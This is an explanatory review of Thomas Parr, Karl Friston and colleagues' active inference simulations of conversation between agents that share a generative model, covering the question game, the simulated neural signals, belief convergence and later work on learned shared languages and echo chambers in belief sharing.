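# Thomas Parr and co-authors on generative models of language and communication

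## What the 2020 paper set out to explain, and the ideas it uses

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, describe a computer model of conversation between two agents, small programs that take in words, hold beliefs and put out words. Their central claim is that if both agents have the same model of how beliefs turn into words, they can align their beliefs just by talking, without needing access to each other's inner workings. In the purest version, they also have no access to what they are talking about.

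Thomas Parr, a clinical neuroscientist, is the second of the paper's six authors, who make its claims jointly. OUCAGS (2025), the University of Oxford's graduate school for clinical academics, lists him as an Academic Clinical Fellow who uses mathematical models of the brain to study the symptoms of neurological disease. In 2020 he was at University College London, where, according to UX Magazine's *Thomas Parr*, he had studied medicine, taken his PhD and worked with Karl Friston. Friston, the first author, is the theoretical neuroscientist who developed active inference, the theory behind the model. Noor Sajid, Catherine Price and Emma Holmes were at the same London centre for brain imaging, and Yan Yufik was at Virtual Structures Research, a company in Maryland.

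Much of Parr's PhD dealt with eye movements. He and his co-authors treat asking a question in conversation as the same sort of act as moving the eyes, since both fetch information that the brain lacks.

### The basic ideas

Suppose someone wants tea and wonders whether the milk carton in the fridge is full or nearly empty. The carton is opaque, so its contents are hidden, but its weight in the hand is not. A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes like the contents produce observations like the weight. This one needs two ingredients. One is a prior, the probability of each possibility before anyone touches the carton: say 50% full, 50% nearly empty. The other is a likelihood, the probability of each observation given each cause: say a nearly empty carton feels light 90% of the time and a full one 10% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

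The model describes how causes produce observations, but the tea drinker has to work back from an observation, that the carton feels light, to its probable cause. This is called inference, or "inverting" the model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the carton is nearly empty is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%. The resulting probabilities, 90% and 10%, form a belief in the technical sense, which is a probability distribution over hidden states and need not be conscious.

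Precision is the confidence of a belief, meaning how narrow its distribution is. A 90/10 belief is more precise than a 60/40 one. The mapping from causes to observations also has a precision, which affects how far an observation can shift a belief. If the milk came in a heavy jug that felt light 60% of the time when nearly empty and 40% of the time when full, the same light feel would raise the belief that it was nearly empty only from 50% to 60%.

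With two possibilities Bayes' rule is easy. With many unknowns that interact, the sum in its denominator gets out of hand, and one needs a way to improve an approximate belief without computing that sum. Variational free energy serves this purpose. For a belief *q* about hidden states *s*, after an observation *o*, it is complexity minus accuracy:

F = D_KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s) ] − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]

The first term, complexity, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the belief and the prior. The second term, accuracy, is the average log probability of the observation under the belief. A good belief accounts for the observation while differing from the prior no more than necessary.

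The carton example shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. If the tea drinker feels the light carton and stays at 50/50, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and free energy is 1.20. Becoming completely certain that the carton is nearly empty improves accuracy but adds much more complexity, and free energy is 0.80. The Bayesian answer, 90/10, gives the lowest possible free energy, 0.69. This minimum equals the surprise of the observation, which is the negative logarithm of its overall probability under the model. That probability is one half here, and it is also called the model's evidence, so lowering surprise is the same as raising evidence. Free energy can equal the surprise but never fall below it, which is why the literature describes it as an upper bound.

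Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to maximise this evidence. Perception changes the belief to fit the observation, while action changes the observation; for example, the tea drinker can shake the carton or go out and buy milk. Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023), in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, describe a creature's generative model as prescriptive as well as descriptive, because it covers the observations the creature expects in the normal course of its life, and action corrects departures from them. On this account a preference is a kind of belief, so the tea drinker "expects" milk in the tea and acts to make that true.

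Free energy depends on an observation, so it can't be used to choose between futures that nobody has observed yet, as Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Five Fristonian Formulae*. A planner instead compares policies, which are sequences of actions, by their expected free energy. This score is low when a policy is expected to bring information or preferred outcomes. Looking inside a milk carton is expected to bring information, for example. Asking a flatmate whether there is any milk left is too, and in the 2020 model, choosing a policy means choosing what to ask.

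### One model for speaking and listening

The flatmate's reply involves a second generative model, in which the hidden cause is what a speaker believes and the observation is a word. Given the question, someone who believes the carton is empty will probably answer "No". The flatmate uses this model to get from a belief to a word, and the tea drinker inverts it to infer the flatmate's belief from the word. Friston and colleagues say they start from a generative model because it can be used in both ways. A recognition model goes only from sounds to meanings, so it would cover understanding but not speaking.

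In the simulations, the speaking agent produces the words that are least surprising given its beliefs. The listening agent adjusts its beliefs so that the words it hears become less surprising. Both agents lower free energy, using the same equations and the same model. The agents have no variable for who is talking, so Parr and his co-authors had to script the turns by hand.

All of this works only if the two flatmates mean the same thing by "No". The 2020 paper relies most heavily on the assumption that both speakers share a generative model, meaning that they map beliefs to words in the same way. This assumption came from earlier work on how people predict each other. If I want to predict you, I need a model of you. But you are predicting me, so my model of you must contain your model of me, which contains my model of you, and so on forever. Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*,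 argue that the regress disappears if two similar brains each assume that the sensations they cause and the sensations the other causes are generated in the same way. Predicting the other is then no harder than predicting oneself. They write that two such brains can predict each other exactly, "at least for short periods of time", though the argument works better for people who are alike.

### From songbirds to sentences

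Friston and Chris Frith, both at University College London, developed the idea by simulating a pair of songbirds. Each bird's generative model had two layers, and each layer was a Lorenz attractor, a set of equations whose solutions follow a recognisable pattern without repeating. The lower layer set the pitch and loudness of the chirps. The upper layer, about ten times slower, changed the behaviour of the lower one so that the chirps grouped into songs. These equations are chaotic, so two copies that start from slightly different states soon diverge.

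In Friston and Frith (2015), *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, the two birds had identical models but random starting expectations, and each alternated between two seconds of singing and two of listening. When they could not hear each other, their songs diverged, as expected with chaotic dynamics. When they could, they synchronized almost at once, and each bird continued the song from where the other had left off. Successive stretches of song differed rather than echoing each other, because both birds were following the same unfolding pattern.

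Changes in precision switched a bird between singing and listening. A singer hears its own song slightly late, and in *A Duet for one* Friston and Frith showed that this delay spoils the song unless the bird discounts what it hears while singing. So in the two-bird simulations, the precision of hearing fell by a factor of about 55 when a bird began to sing, while the precision of the signals from its own vocal muscles rose by a factor of about 3,000. A bird could sing or listen but not both, and the researchers set the timetable for switching, much as in the later model of conversation.

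Friston and Frith also ran a simulation without the generous assumption that both birds have identical models. In one bird, they halved the parameter that sets how strongly the slow layer drives the fast one, from 1 to 0.5. Both birds updated this parameter from what they heard, and over 32 one-second exchanges the two values converged and the birds synchronized. When the birds could not hear each other, both lost their repertoire, even the one with the richer song, and the singing died out by about the sixteenth exchange. This happened because silence is best explained by a model that has nothing to sing.

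This is a thin basis for a theory of how people come to share a language. The birds had only one parameter to learn, and Friston and Frith report that it took them several tries to find one the birds could learn efficiently. The songs also had no meaning. "We do not pretend this is a meaningful model of linguistic communication," they write, adding that it isn't one of songbirds either. The simulations do show that coupled systems that predict each other can synchronize, as Christiaan Huygens saw pendulum clocks do when they hung from the same beam. Friston and Frith offer this synchrony as a "formal metaphor" for communication, which seems about right.

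Moving from song to sentences required discrete units and choices between them. Parr and colleagues made this change because language comes in units such as phonemes and words, and because comparing a few alternative sequences is simpler than comparing continuous trajectories. Much of the method came from *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2017), on which Parr was the third of five authors. A deep temporal model is a layered generative model whose higher levels change more slowly than its lower ones. Friston and colleagues compare it to a clock, where the second hand goes all the way round for each tick of the minute hand.

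Their demonstration was a simulated reader that had to decide whether a four-word sentence was happy or sad, knowing that there were only six possible sentences. The "words" were arrangements of small pictures that stood in for letters: a bird next to a cat meant *flee*, a bird next to seeds meant *feed*, and a bird diagonally across from seeds meant *wait*. The upper level of the model represented the sentence and the reader's place in it, while the lower level represented the current word and where the eye was pointing. Because the reader could use its belief about the sentence to predict which words were likely to come next, it could sample a few informative pictures and move on. The 2020 model has the same outline, with questions in place of eye movements and spoken words in place of pictures.

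The push to apply these ideas to conversation came from the 27th Ernst Strüngmann Forum. According to the introduction to the Forum's *The Neocortex*, the meeting brought 48 experts to Frankfurt from 8 to 13 April 2018 to discuss the cerebral cortex. One group discussed human cognition and chose to concentrate on language. It concluded that the brain activity that accompanies language should emerge naturally, given the right kind of generative model. Friston and colleagues present their paper as a formal analysis of that conclusion.

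Parr and colleagues left sound out of their model. Their agents exchange whole words, and they note that the model would apply just as well to text messages. The step between words and the acoustic signal belongs to a companion project, "active listening", which five of the same six authors published with another colleague, also in 2020. Speech is continuous and words vary in length, so a listener has to work out where each one begins and ends. As Parr and colleagues summarize it, the active listening model first picks out plausible boundaries by applying a threshold to the loudness contour of the signal. It then treats each way of dividing the signal as a hypothesis and keeps the one with the most evidence, which it approximates using free energy. Their example is a speaker who alternates between "triangle" and "square", and a listener with a small vocabulary and a prior belief that words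 for shapes are likely. Joining the two models could show how noise disrupts a conversation, but Parr and colleagues leave that for later work.

### The kind of evidence on offer

The evidence in the 2020 paper consists of simulations. Friston and colleagues built the generative model by hand, deciding what there was to talk about, which sentence forms existed and which word could follow which. There were no human participants, and the agents did not train on any text. As the agents talked, they updated their beliefs about the scene, but the model's parameters stayed fixed, and so did the way the agents put beliefs into words. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this and name language acquisition as a problem for future work. They also note that the simulated brain signals resemble patterns familiar from recordings of people, but they did not fit the model to anyone's data.

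A simulation like this can show that a given generative model is enough to produce a sensible exchange, but it is a poor test of active inference itself. The authors come close to saying so when they write that once one commits to the theory, there is "little latitude" for hypotheses about how language processing works, and that the open question is which generative model could explain the responses. Data could help to answer that question. For instance, the paper's model keeps syntax and semantics as separate variables, which is a disputed view of how the brain handles language. The authors suggest that researchers could compare this model with rival structures to see which has more evidence in real recordings, but they did not make that comparison.

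## How a simulated speaker chooses its questions and words

The agents in the 2020 simulations play a small version of Twenty Questions. A scene has two objects, one on top of the other, and each is a square or a triangle and either red or green, which makes 16 possible scenes. One player knows the scene, and the other must identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Four well-chosen questions are enough, since four answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenes, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer.

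Friston and colleagues give the agent a generative model with two levels, an upper one for phrases and a lower one for words. Both levels consist of factors, separate variables that each have a few possible values.

The upper level has nine factors. The narrative factor tracks whether the current phrase is a prompt, a question or an answer, always in that order. The prompt only cues the question and carries no information. Another factor holds the question type, which is shape, location or colour. Three more hold the topic: a noun (square or triangle), an adjective (red or green) and an adverb (above or below). The last four describe the scene, with a shape and a colour for each object. The topic can be "triangle" when there is no triangle in the scene, just as people can discuss whether there is milk in an empty fridge. The agent chooses the question type and topic from 24 combinations,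 but it can't control the scene or the order of the phrases.

Separate beliefs about the nine upper-level factors need only 20 probabilities, while a single list of every combination of their values would have 1,152 entries. But separate beliefs can lose information about how the factors are related. If the agent learns that the lower object is not a red square, three combinations of colour and shape remain, so red and square should each have a probability of one third. An agent that stores only those two probabilities and multiplies them still gives the red square a probability of one ninth.

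### From a belief to a sentence

Four arrays of numbers, called A, B, C and D, specify how all these factors behave. Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017) set out the scheme that the conversation model uses in *The graphical brain*. D holds the probabilities of the starting states, and B holds the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, with a different version of B for each choice the agent can make. A holds the probability of each observation given the hidden states. C holds a score for each observation, with lower scores for the ones the agent prefers. In the two-level model, the lower level's D depends on the upper level, and the lower level restarts from that D with each new phrase.

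The lower level has factors for syntax and semantics. The states of the syntax factor are positions in a phrase. Some stand for a fixed word such as "Ready" or "Is", some are slots for a noun, adjective or adverb, and some are punctuation marks that end the phrase. The topic at the upper level supplies the semantic content that fills the slots.

Suppose the agent is going to ask "Is a red triangle above?" At the upper level, the narrative factor is "question" and the topic is triangle, red and above. The lower level's D array sets the starting point, which is "Is" for every type of question. The B array then moves the syntax factor through the word order for this type, including the adjective, noun and adverb slots, to the question mark. At each step, the A array combines the position with the content to give a word, so the noun slot with "triangle" as the content gives "triangle".

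The narrative factor then moves on to "answer", and D starts the lower level at "Yes" if the topic matches the scene and at "No" if it doesn't. Most of the communication in the model depends on this mapping, which one player uses to answer and the other inverts to learn about the scene. The listener can't interpret "Yes" without remembering the question, so the upper level keeps the question type and topic the same until the answer has arrived.

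### Choosing what to ask

The agent compares possible questions by their expected free energy:

G(π) = − E_q[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) ] − E_q[ ln p(o) ]

Here π is a policy, s stands for the hidden states and o for the observation the agent expects from the policy. The first part is the expected information gain, or how far the answer would shift the agent's beliefs on average. The second part measures how well the answer would suit the agent's preferences, which are represented in active inference as a probability, p(o). Both parts have a minus sign, so the best policy has the lowest G.

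Friston and colleagues gave the agent a slight preference for "Yes", with a cost of −1/4 for "Yes" and +1/4 for "No". G is the expected cost minus the expected information gain. The 2020 paper doesn't list scores for individual questions, but readers can calculate them from these costs, assuming noiseless answers.

At the start, when all 16 scenes are equally probable, "Is a square below?" has an even chance of a "Yes". Its answer provides ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and its expected cost is zero. "Is a red square below?" has a one-in-four chance of a "Yes". Its answer provides −¼ ln ¼ − ¾ ln ¾, or 0.562 nats, on average, and its expected cost is ¾ × ¼ − ¼ × ¼, or 0.125.

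| Stage of the game | Question | Chance of "Yes" | Information (nats) | Expected cost | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Is a square below? | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Start | Is a red square below? | 1/4 | 0.562 | 0.125 | −0.437 |
| After a first "Yes" | Is a square below? (again) | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| After a first "Yes" | Is a green square below? | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

So the agent asks the simpler question first. The authors attribute this to its better chance of getting a "Yes", but that explains only about half of the 0.256 gap between the two questions' scores. The preference for "Yes" contributes 0.125 and information contributes 0.131, so an agent with no preference would also start with the simpler question. Parr and colleagues described the game again in 2023 and wrote that the agent asks questions purely to gain information. This leaves out the preference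 for "Yes", though that preference doesn't change the first choice.

The preference could matter more later. Once the agent knows there is a square below, asking about it again would be certain to get a "Yes" and would provide no information, for a score of −0.25. With costs of −1 and +1 instead, the repeated question would score −1 and beat every informative question on the list, so the agent would keep asking about the square. Parr and co-authors write that their agent doesn't need to revisit settled issues, which is true at the costs they chose.

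The model turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax function, so the simulated speaker is more likely, but not certain, to ask the better question. Taken at face value, a gap of 0.256 between two scores makes the better question about 1.3 times as probable as the other. A precision parameter can increase this preference for better questions.

### Choosing the words, and playing a full game

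Once the agent has a policy, it says the word that is least surprising under its beliefs, which is the one that minimises −E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]. This quantity comes from the accuracy part of variational free energy. The complexity part doesn't depend on which word comes next, so it drops out. Parr and his co-authors compare speaking with movement. In active inference, the brain predicts where the arm will be and reflexes move it there. Similarly, the agent predicts what it will hear and then says it.

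This rule hides how sure a speaker is. If the choice is between "Yes" and "No", a speaker who is 60% sure that the lower square is red says "Yes", and so does one who is 99% sure. (The model also has an "I'm not sure" answer, which matters more when two uncertain agents talk to each other.)

In the first full simulation, an agent talked to a copy of the model that had precise beliefs about the scene, a green square on top of a red one. The game had six exchanges, each with a prompt, a question and an answer. The agent started without knowing the shapes or colours. It learned from its first question that there was a square below. It then asked whether that square was green, and inferred from the answer "No" that it was red. It identified the upper object with two similar questions. The roles then switched, and the agent correctly answered two questions about the scene.

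The agent needed only four questions, which is the minimum. But Friston and colleagues show only one game, and the agent had an exact copy of the rules that produced the answers. The result is good evidence that calculating expected free energy leads to sensible questions when the agent's model of the conversation is right, but we can learn little from it about how an agent would cope with a wrong model.

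The agent's confidence also changed in two odd ways during the run. After it had worked out that the lower square was red, its confidence fell slightly during the next exchange. Parr and his co-authors had slowed belief updating to match the timing of real brain responses, so the agent's beliefs never quite settled. Its confidence then recovered when it answered a question about that square, because it treated its own "Yes" as new evidence. People don't normally learn that something is true by saying it aloud, but this agent doesn't track who is speaking and gives its own words as much weight as anyone else's.

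### The simulated brain signals

To simulate brain activity from the agent's beliefs, the authors assume that a population of neurons represents each value of each factor. Its average voltage represents the logarithm of the agent's probability for that value, and its firing rate represents the probability itself. When a word arrives, the voltages move in small steps towards values with lower free energy, and these movements serve as the simulated electrical signal. The agent's confidence in its policies represents dopamine. This confidence jumps after each answer, and the jumps get smaller as the scene becomes clearer.

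The most prominent neural result is theta-gamma coupling, which researchers often observe when people listen to speech. Theta is a brain rhythm of about 4 to 8 cycles per second, and gamma is a faster one, usually taken to begin at around 30. When the two are coupled, the strength of gamma rises and falls in step with theta. The authors call this coupling "an emergent property of belief updating".

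In the simulation, fast activity is nested in a slow rhythm because of how Parr and co-authors set up the timing. Each word gets 16 rounds of updating at 16 milliseconds each, so a word takes 256 milliseconds and words arrive 3.9 times a second, at the bottom edge of the theta band. Every word sets off a burst of faster activity. They partly acknowledge that the setup produces this coupling when they call it "a necessary result of the hierarchical modelling". They also chose the timing to make the simulated responses resemble real ones.

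The gamma part of the claim is even weaker. The plots cover 4 to 32 cycles per second, a range that ends about where gamma begins, and a simulation with 16-millisecond steps can't represent any frequency above 31.25. The timing of the upper level, which updates once per phrase, is also a problem. The plots draw each phrase as 250 milliseconds long, but at the paper's own pace a four-word sentence takes about a second. A series of such sentences would then set off bursts at the upper level about once a second, well below the theta range.

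Recorded brain rhythms depend on the pace of speech. *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension* describes an earlier experiment in which people heard 250-millisecond syllables grouped into two-syllable phrases and one-second sentences. Recordings of the magnetic fields from their brains had peaks at 4, 2 and 1 cycles per second, matching the rates of the syllables, phrases and sentences. It is therefore reasonable for a model to produce a rhythm at the rate of the words, but almost any model that takes in one word at a time would produce one, so the rhythm is poor evidence for this model in particular.

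Evidence that the coupling between theta and gamma rhythms is useful would be more informative. Hovsepyan, Olasagasti and Giraud (2020), in *Combining predictive coding and neural oscillations enables online syllable recognition*, built both rhythms into a model that picks out syllables in continuous speech. The model recognised syllables best when it used the coupling to line up its predictions with the sound.

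The second neural prediction concerns surprise. Friston and colleagues reran the fifth exchange, in which the agent was confident that the lower square was red, and supplied a "No" where the correct answer was "Yes". The simulated response lasted longer and peaked later than in the original run, because the agent had to undo a confident belief. The agent ended up slightly favouring green. They find the shape of the response "remarkably similar" to two signals recorded from the scalp. One is the P300, a positive wave that peaks about 300 milliseconds or more after an unexpected event. The other is the N400, a negative wave around 400 milliseconds after a word that is hard to fit into its context.

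Resembling both waves at once is a weak test of the model, because the waves have opposite polarity and experimenters evoke them in different ways. A convincing model should predict when each will occur. The authors leave that for future work and suggest simulating violations at different levels of the model. They were similarly modest about the companion model of speech sounds, writing in *Active listening* that they did not aim to simulate any particular wave or the results of any particular study.

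Other researchers have made predictions about the N400 that can be tested against recordings. Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, trained a neural network on a large body of text and measured how much each word changed the network's representation of the sentence's meaning. They used these changes to predict the size of the N400 in people processing natural sentences. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, explained several N400 effects with word probabilities from the language model GPT-3.

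No study seems to have fitted the 2020 conversation model to brain recordings. The closest work is *A deep hierarchy of predictions enables online meaning extraction* (Su, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023), which uses a different layered model that works from sounds through syllables and words up to the context of a sentence. In one of its test sentences, "One more ace wins the tennis", "ace" could mean a playing card until the last word. The model was more uncertain after "ace" than after the unambiguous "sprint", and its beliefs changed more when a later word resolved the ambiguity. Both differences were in the same direction as effects in an earlier study of people's brain responses, although the second effect was only marginally significant there. The comparison is qualitative, but it links particular quantities in the model to particular brain measurements, which the 2020 paper doesn't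 do.

### How little grammar there is

Friston and colleagues write that there is "no need to handcraft any rules or grammar" to get the behaviour in their simulations. This is fair for the order of the questions, which nobody scripted, but hard to accept for the sentences. The B array at the lower level is a handmade grammar, with three forms of question and two sorts of answer, and the agent learns none of it. The authors concede that their "syntaxes" are just sequences of words, and that traditional definitions would not count all of them as syntax. For instance, the model can't put one clause inside another, so it can't ask "Is the square that is below the triangle red?"

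In *Natural language syntax complies with the free-energy principle*, Murphy, Holmes and Friston (2024) connect the complexity term in free energy with a proposal from linguistics that the mind builds sentences by the most economical route. They compared a small number of grammatical constructions with ungrammatical alternatives, measuring how deeply each structure was nested and how far a standard compression algorithm could shorten its description. These measures distinguished the grammatical versions from the alternatives, a suggestive result from few examples. They also say that "complies" does not mean the principle makes specific, direct predictions about how people use language. They don't add a richer grammar to the conversation model.

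The 2020 paper describes a technical change that such a grammar would need. In its model, each factor moves from state to state by its own rules once the agent has chosen a policy. To separate word order from content more realistically, the next state of one factor would have to depend on the current state of another. Parr, Demirel and colleagues (2026) made this change in a model of fluent speech, in *Cycles of Discourse, Speech Dysfluency, and Active Inference*. Their agent keeps track of the current word, its position within that word and who is speaking. The current word determines how many speech sounds must pass before the next word can begin. When they made the agent less certain about its next word, it paused and repeated the starts of words, much as people who stutter do.

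This newer model still has no real grammar. Its vocabulary is 16 random strings of speech sounds, and its word order comes from six random sequences. Parr and colleagues avoided real English words so as not to suggest that the model could handle meaning or syntax, both of which they leave for later work.

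## How two simulated speakers come to hold the same beliefs

In the game described so far, a copy of the model that knew the scene supplied the answers and stood in for the outside world. Friston and colleagues then replace this copy with a second agent and remove the outside world, so neither agent can check its beliefs against it. They call this "pure communication" because every observation is a word from one of the two agents.

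In most active inference models, an agent acts on the world, the world changes, and the agent observes the result. In pure communication, an agent acts by saying a word, and that word is the next observation for both agents, with no change in the world in between. Only one agent can speak at a time, so each word comes from one agent's beliefs.

### Why the beliefs converge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tea drinker is 50% sure there is milk and the flatmate is 60% sure. Under the model they share, "Yes" has a probability of 95% if there is milk and 5% if there isn't. When asked, the flatmate says "Yes", the answer that best fits its beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the tea drinker is now 95% sure there is milk. If the flatmate works like the simulated agents, it also treats its own "Yes" as evidence and goes from 60% to 97%. Both would now give the same answer, so neither would be much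 surprised by the other.

They have also become confident about something that neither had much reason to believe. The flatmate's information was only slightly better than a coin toss, and the answer "Yes" doesn't convey that.

Convergence isn't inevitable even in the milk example, although Friston and colleagues call it the "inevitable endpoint" of such an exchange. If one flatmate is 99% sure that there is milk and the other is 99% sure that there isn't, a "Yes" from one and a "No" from the other cancel exactly, so both end up where they started, however long they alternate. If the believer in milk answers twice in a row, though, the sceptic's belief that there is milk goes from 1% to 78%. The 2020 paper includes no conversation between two confident agents who disagree, so it is unclear how the full model would handle one.

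### Lessons, stories and shared delusions

The paper's two-agent conversations use the same scenes and questions as before. In the simplest one, a confident agent believes a green square is on top of a red square, and an uncertain agent asks the questions. The uncertain agent learns the scene from four answers and then answers two test questions correctly, as it did when it talked to the stand-in for the world.

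Learning is much slower when the confident agent asks the questions and the learner has to answer them. The learner answers "not sure" to two questions about colour. It is then asked whether there is a red triangle above, and it answers "No", which is probably right because a red triangle is only one of four possible combinations. After hearing its own "No", the learner becomes convinced that the upper object isn't a red triangle and starts to favour a green square. When the same question comes up again, its answer strengthens this belief.

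The learner matches the confident agent's belief in a green square by luck. Ruling out a red triangle leaves three combinations that should be equally probable, but the learner prefers the green square, probably because it holds separate beliefs about colour and shape. Green and square each have a probability of two thirds, and multiplying them gives the green square 4/9 instead of 1/3. The learner would have reached the same conclusion if the confident agent had believed in a green triangle.

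Friston and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the questions, which don't target what the learner is unsure about. This is because the agents choose questions using expected free energy, which measures what the *asker* would learn, and an agent that knows the scene expects to learn nothing. To teach well, it would need some idea of what the learner doesn't know, but these agents have no separate representation of each other's beliefs.

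The confident agent can also ask and answer its own questions while the learner listens, which Parr and co-authors compare to storytelling. After four rounds, the learner is fairly sure about most of the scene and answers both test questions correctly. However, it is still unsure whether the lower object is a red square or a red triangle, and it leans towards the triangle, while the storyteller believes it is a square. So an agent can pass the test without fully sharing its partner's beliefs.

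When both agents start out uncertain, they keep telling each other that they are not sure, and neither learns anything. They appear to know that they are uncertain, although they have no hidden state that represents their own uncertainty. Friston and colleagues explain this behaviour with an example in which someone thinks about numbers from 1 to 100 and can either report one or say "not sure". In the model, the probability of reporting a number is 0.9 and the probability of saying "not sure" is 0.1, whatever the person believes. If the person has a definite number in mind, reporting it is nine times as probable as saying "not sure". If the person has no idea, the 0.9 is divided among 100 numbers, so each gets 0.009, and "not sure" is about 11 times as probable as any particular number.

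When "Yes" and "No" are the only definite answers, probability is spread much less thinly. By the same arithmetic, "not sure" would need a probability above one third to beat two equally probable answers. The agents' actual rule for choosing words favours "not sure" more, because it averages *log* probabilities and so gives a very low score to an answer with an even chance of being flatly wrong. Because "not sure" is equally probable whatever the scene is, hearing it gives neither agent a reason to change its beliefs.

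Friston and colleagues then set the probability of "I'm not sure" to zero, so the agents must say "Yes" or "No" even when they are guessing, and both treat each guess as evidence about the scene. Their initial uncertainty is unstable. After a few answers, they begin to favour one scene, later answers agree with it, and both become confident that they are discussing the same pair of objects, even though the objects don't exist. The researchers call this a *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, though they add that it could also be seen as joint creative thinking.

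### Agreement as a measure of success

In their 2023 review, Parr and colleagues write that successful communication results in synchronised beliefs, which psycholinguists call common ground. By that standard, the *folie à deux* is a success, perhaps a greater one than the storytelling run, where the listener learned mostly true things but was left with some doubt. Pure communication excluded the truth by design. As a result, the simulations explain how speakers come to agree, but very little about why people should trust what they agree on.

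Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, criticise the view that the function of communication is to align people's mental states. They are responding to an account by Vasil and colleagues that builds on the work of Friston and Frith, not to the question game. They accept that people in conversation copy each other's sentence structures, word choices and accents. But they argue that communication serves to coordinate joint action, and that the kind and degree of alignment people need depends on what they are doing. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs need to agree on when to turn, even if they have different opinions of the sofa.

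This objection seems right about conversation in general, and the 2020 simulations offer no evidence against it, because their agents do nothing together except talk. The objection is less of a problem for active inference as a theory, because expected free energy has a term for preferred outcomes, which could include getting the sofa downstairs. In the question game, the only preference is a slight one for hearing "Yes".

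### Where a shared model could come from

The agents agree so easily because they begin with the same mapping from beliefs to words. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) criticizes simulations with several agents for mostly giving them all the same generative model, which doesn't fit agents with different experiences, abilities and goals. Its agents keep separate models of themselves and of others, which is roughly what the confident agent would need to ask its pupil useful questions. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) also gives each agent a private generative model. Its agents may observe an object differently, but their beliefs are connected because the object is the same.

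In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) kept much of the shared model but asked whether agents could learn the part that links beliefs to sounds. In their simulations, three agents sit back to back and keep watch, like birds looking out for predators. Each can see about a third of the horizon. A person stands or walks around them, at one of nine locations and one of two distances, and an agent can tell a friend from a foe only when the person is close. The agents can't see motion directly, so they infer it from successive positions.

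This brings back the outside world that pure communication left out. The agents also broadcast their beliefs about the person's location, distance and friendliness at every step, rather than taking turns or forming sentences. The "word" for each belief contains the whole probability distribution, so the other agents can tell how confident the speaker is and give uncertain beliefs less weight, which a bare "Yes" doesn't allow. Unlike the 2020 agents, these agents don't hear themselves, so they can't mistake their own words for new evidence.

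In one simulation, the person walked clockwise around the group for eight steps, or about two seconds. Without communication, the agent that saw the person last formed a precise belief about the location only at the fifth step. With communication, it formed one by the third, before it had seen the person. But the agent that saw the person first had slightly higher free energy at one step when it could hear the others. Parr and co-authors suggest that the other agents distracted it a little.

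They then gave one agent a "child" that saw and heard the same things as its parent but didn't know which sounds went with which states. The child learned by counting how often each sound and state occurred together. After 32 episodes of 16 steps each, about two minutes of simulated time, it had learned the language almost completely. It replaced its parent, the next agent got a child, and so on until all the original agents were gone. Their successors used nearly the same language, with slightly less precise words for distance and friendliness.

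In the final language experiment, all three agents started with random links between states and sounds. Their links for location became nearly identical within about 128 episodes. After 512 episodes, almost every location had its own word, although two neighbouring locations shared one. The words differed from those in the earlier simulations, so these agents and the earlier ones wouldn't have understood each other.

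This is an advance on giving the agents a language, but they already shared nine locations, the distances between them and the distinction between friend and foe, and only had to agree on labels. They were also built with a bias towards a precise code. An agent accepts a change to its links more readily if the change makes sounds more informative about states. It also tries sparser sets of links and favours them when the evidence supports them. The authors write that agents acquire precise mappings "because this is what they expect to acquire a priori".

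They also acknowledge that their agents share concepts, and describe a common frame of reference as a requirement for sharing beliefs. They think each agent could in principle define locations relative to itself if it had its own mapping between those locations and the shared words, but they didn't simulate this. A language learner whose concepts differ from its teachers' would be a harder and more interesting case.

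Another experiment supports the idea that language can help an agent learn at least what the concepts look like. The researchers gave one agent the language but removed its knowledge of how the states of the world look. It caught up with the other agents in about 64 episodes when it could hear them, but its inferences were still poor after 512 episodes when it couldn't.

### When sharing beliefs does harm

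A belief combines what an agent has just observed with what it believed beforehand, so when agents broadcast whole beliefs, listeners can't separate the two. The 2024 paper compares the result to a "hive mind", in which agents inherit each other's prior beliefs as well as their evidence.

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, tested this method in a search game. Their agents search a network of locations for an object, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time. In one simulation, two agents began with a weak belief that the object was at one of two locations, and the researchers stopped them from moving so they couldn't gather more evidence. The agents still became more and more confident, because each kept hearing its own opinion back from the other. Çatal and colleagues call this effect an echo chamber. In another simulation, four agents started with a strong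 and false belief about where the object was. All four eventually visited the place and found nothing, but none could rule it out because the others' beliefs outweighed what it had seen, an effect the researchers call self-doubt.

Both come from counting the same prior belief more than once. Suppose two agents have heard the same rumour, which makes them 60% sure that the object is in one of two places rather than the other, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If each treats the other's belief as independent evidence, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A second round takes them to 84% and a third to 96%, though neither has looked for the object. This happens even if the agents can't hear themselves, because each hears its own opinion repeated by the other.

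Çatal and colleagues propose that agents should share only the likelihood, meaning what their latest observation implies about where the object is. Each agent can then use what the others observe. When the researchers reran the two simulations this way, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared. They also compared the methods across every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five repeats of each. Agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared whole beliefs, and both groups did better than agents that didn't communicate. Sharing whole beliefs therefore seems to do harm mainly when agents already share a bad prior.

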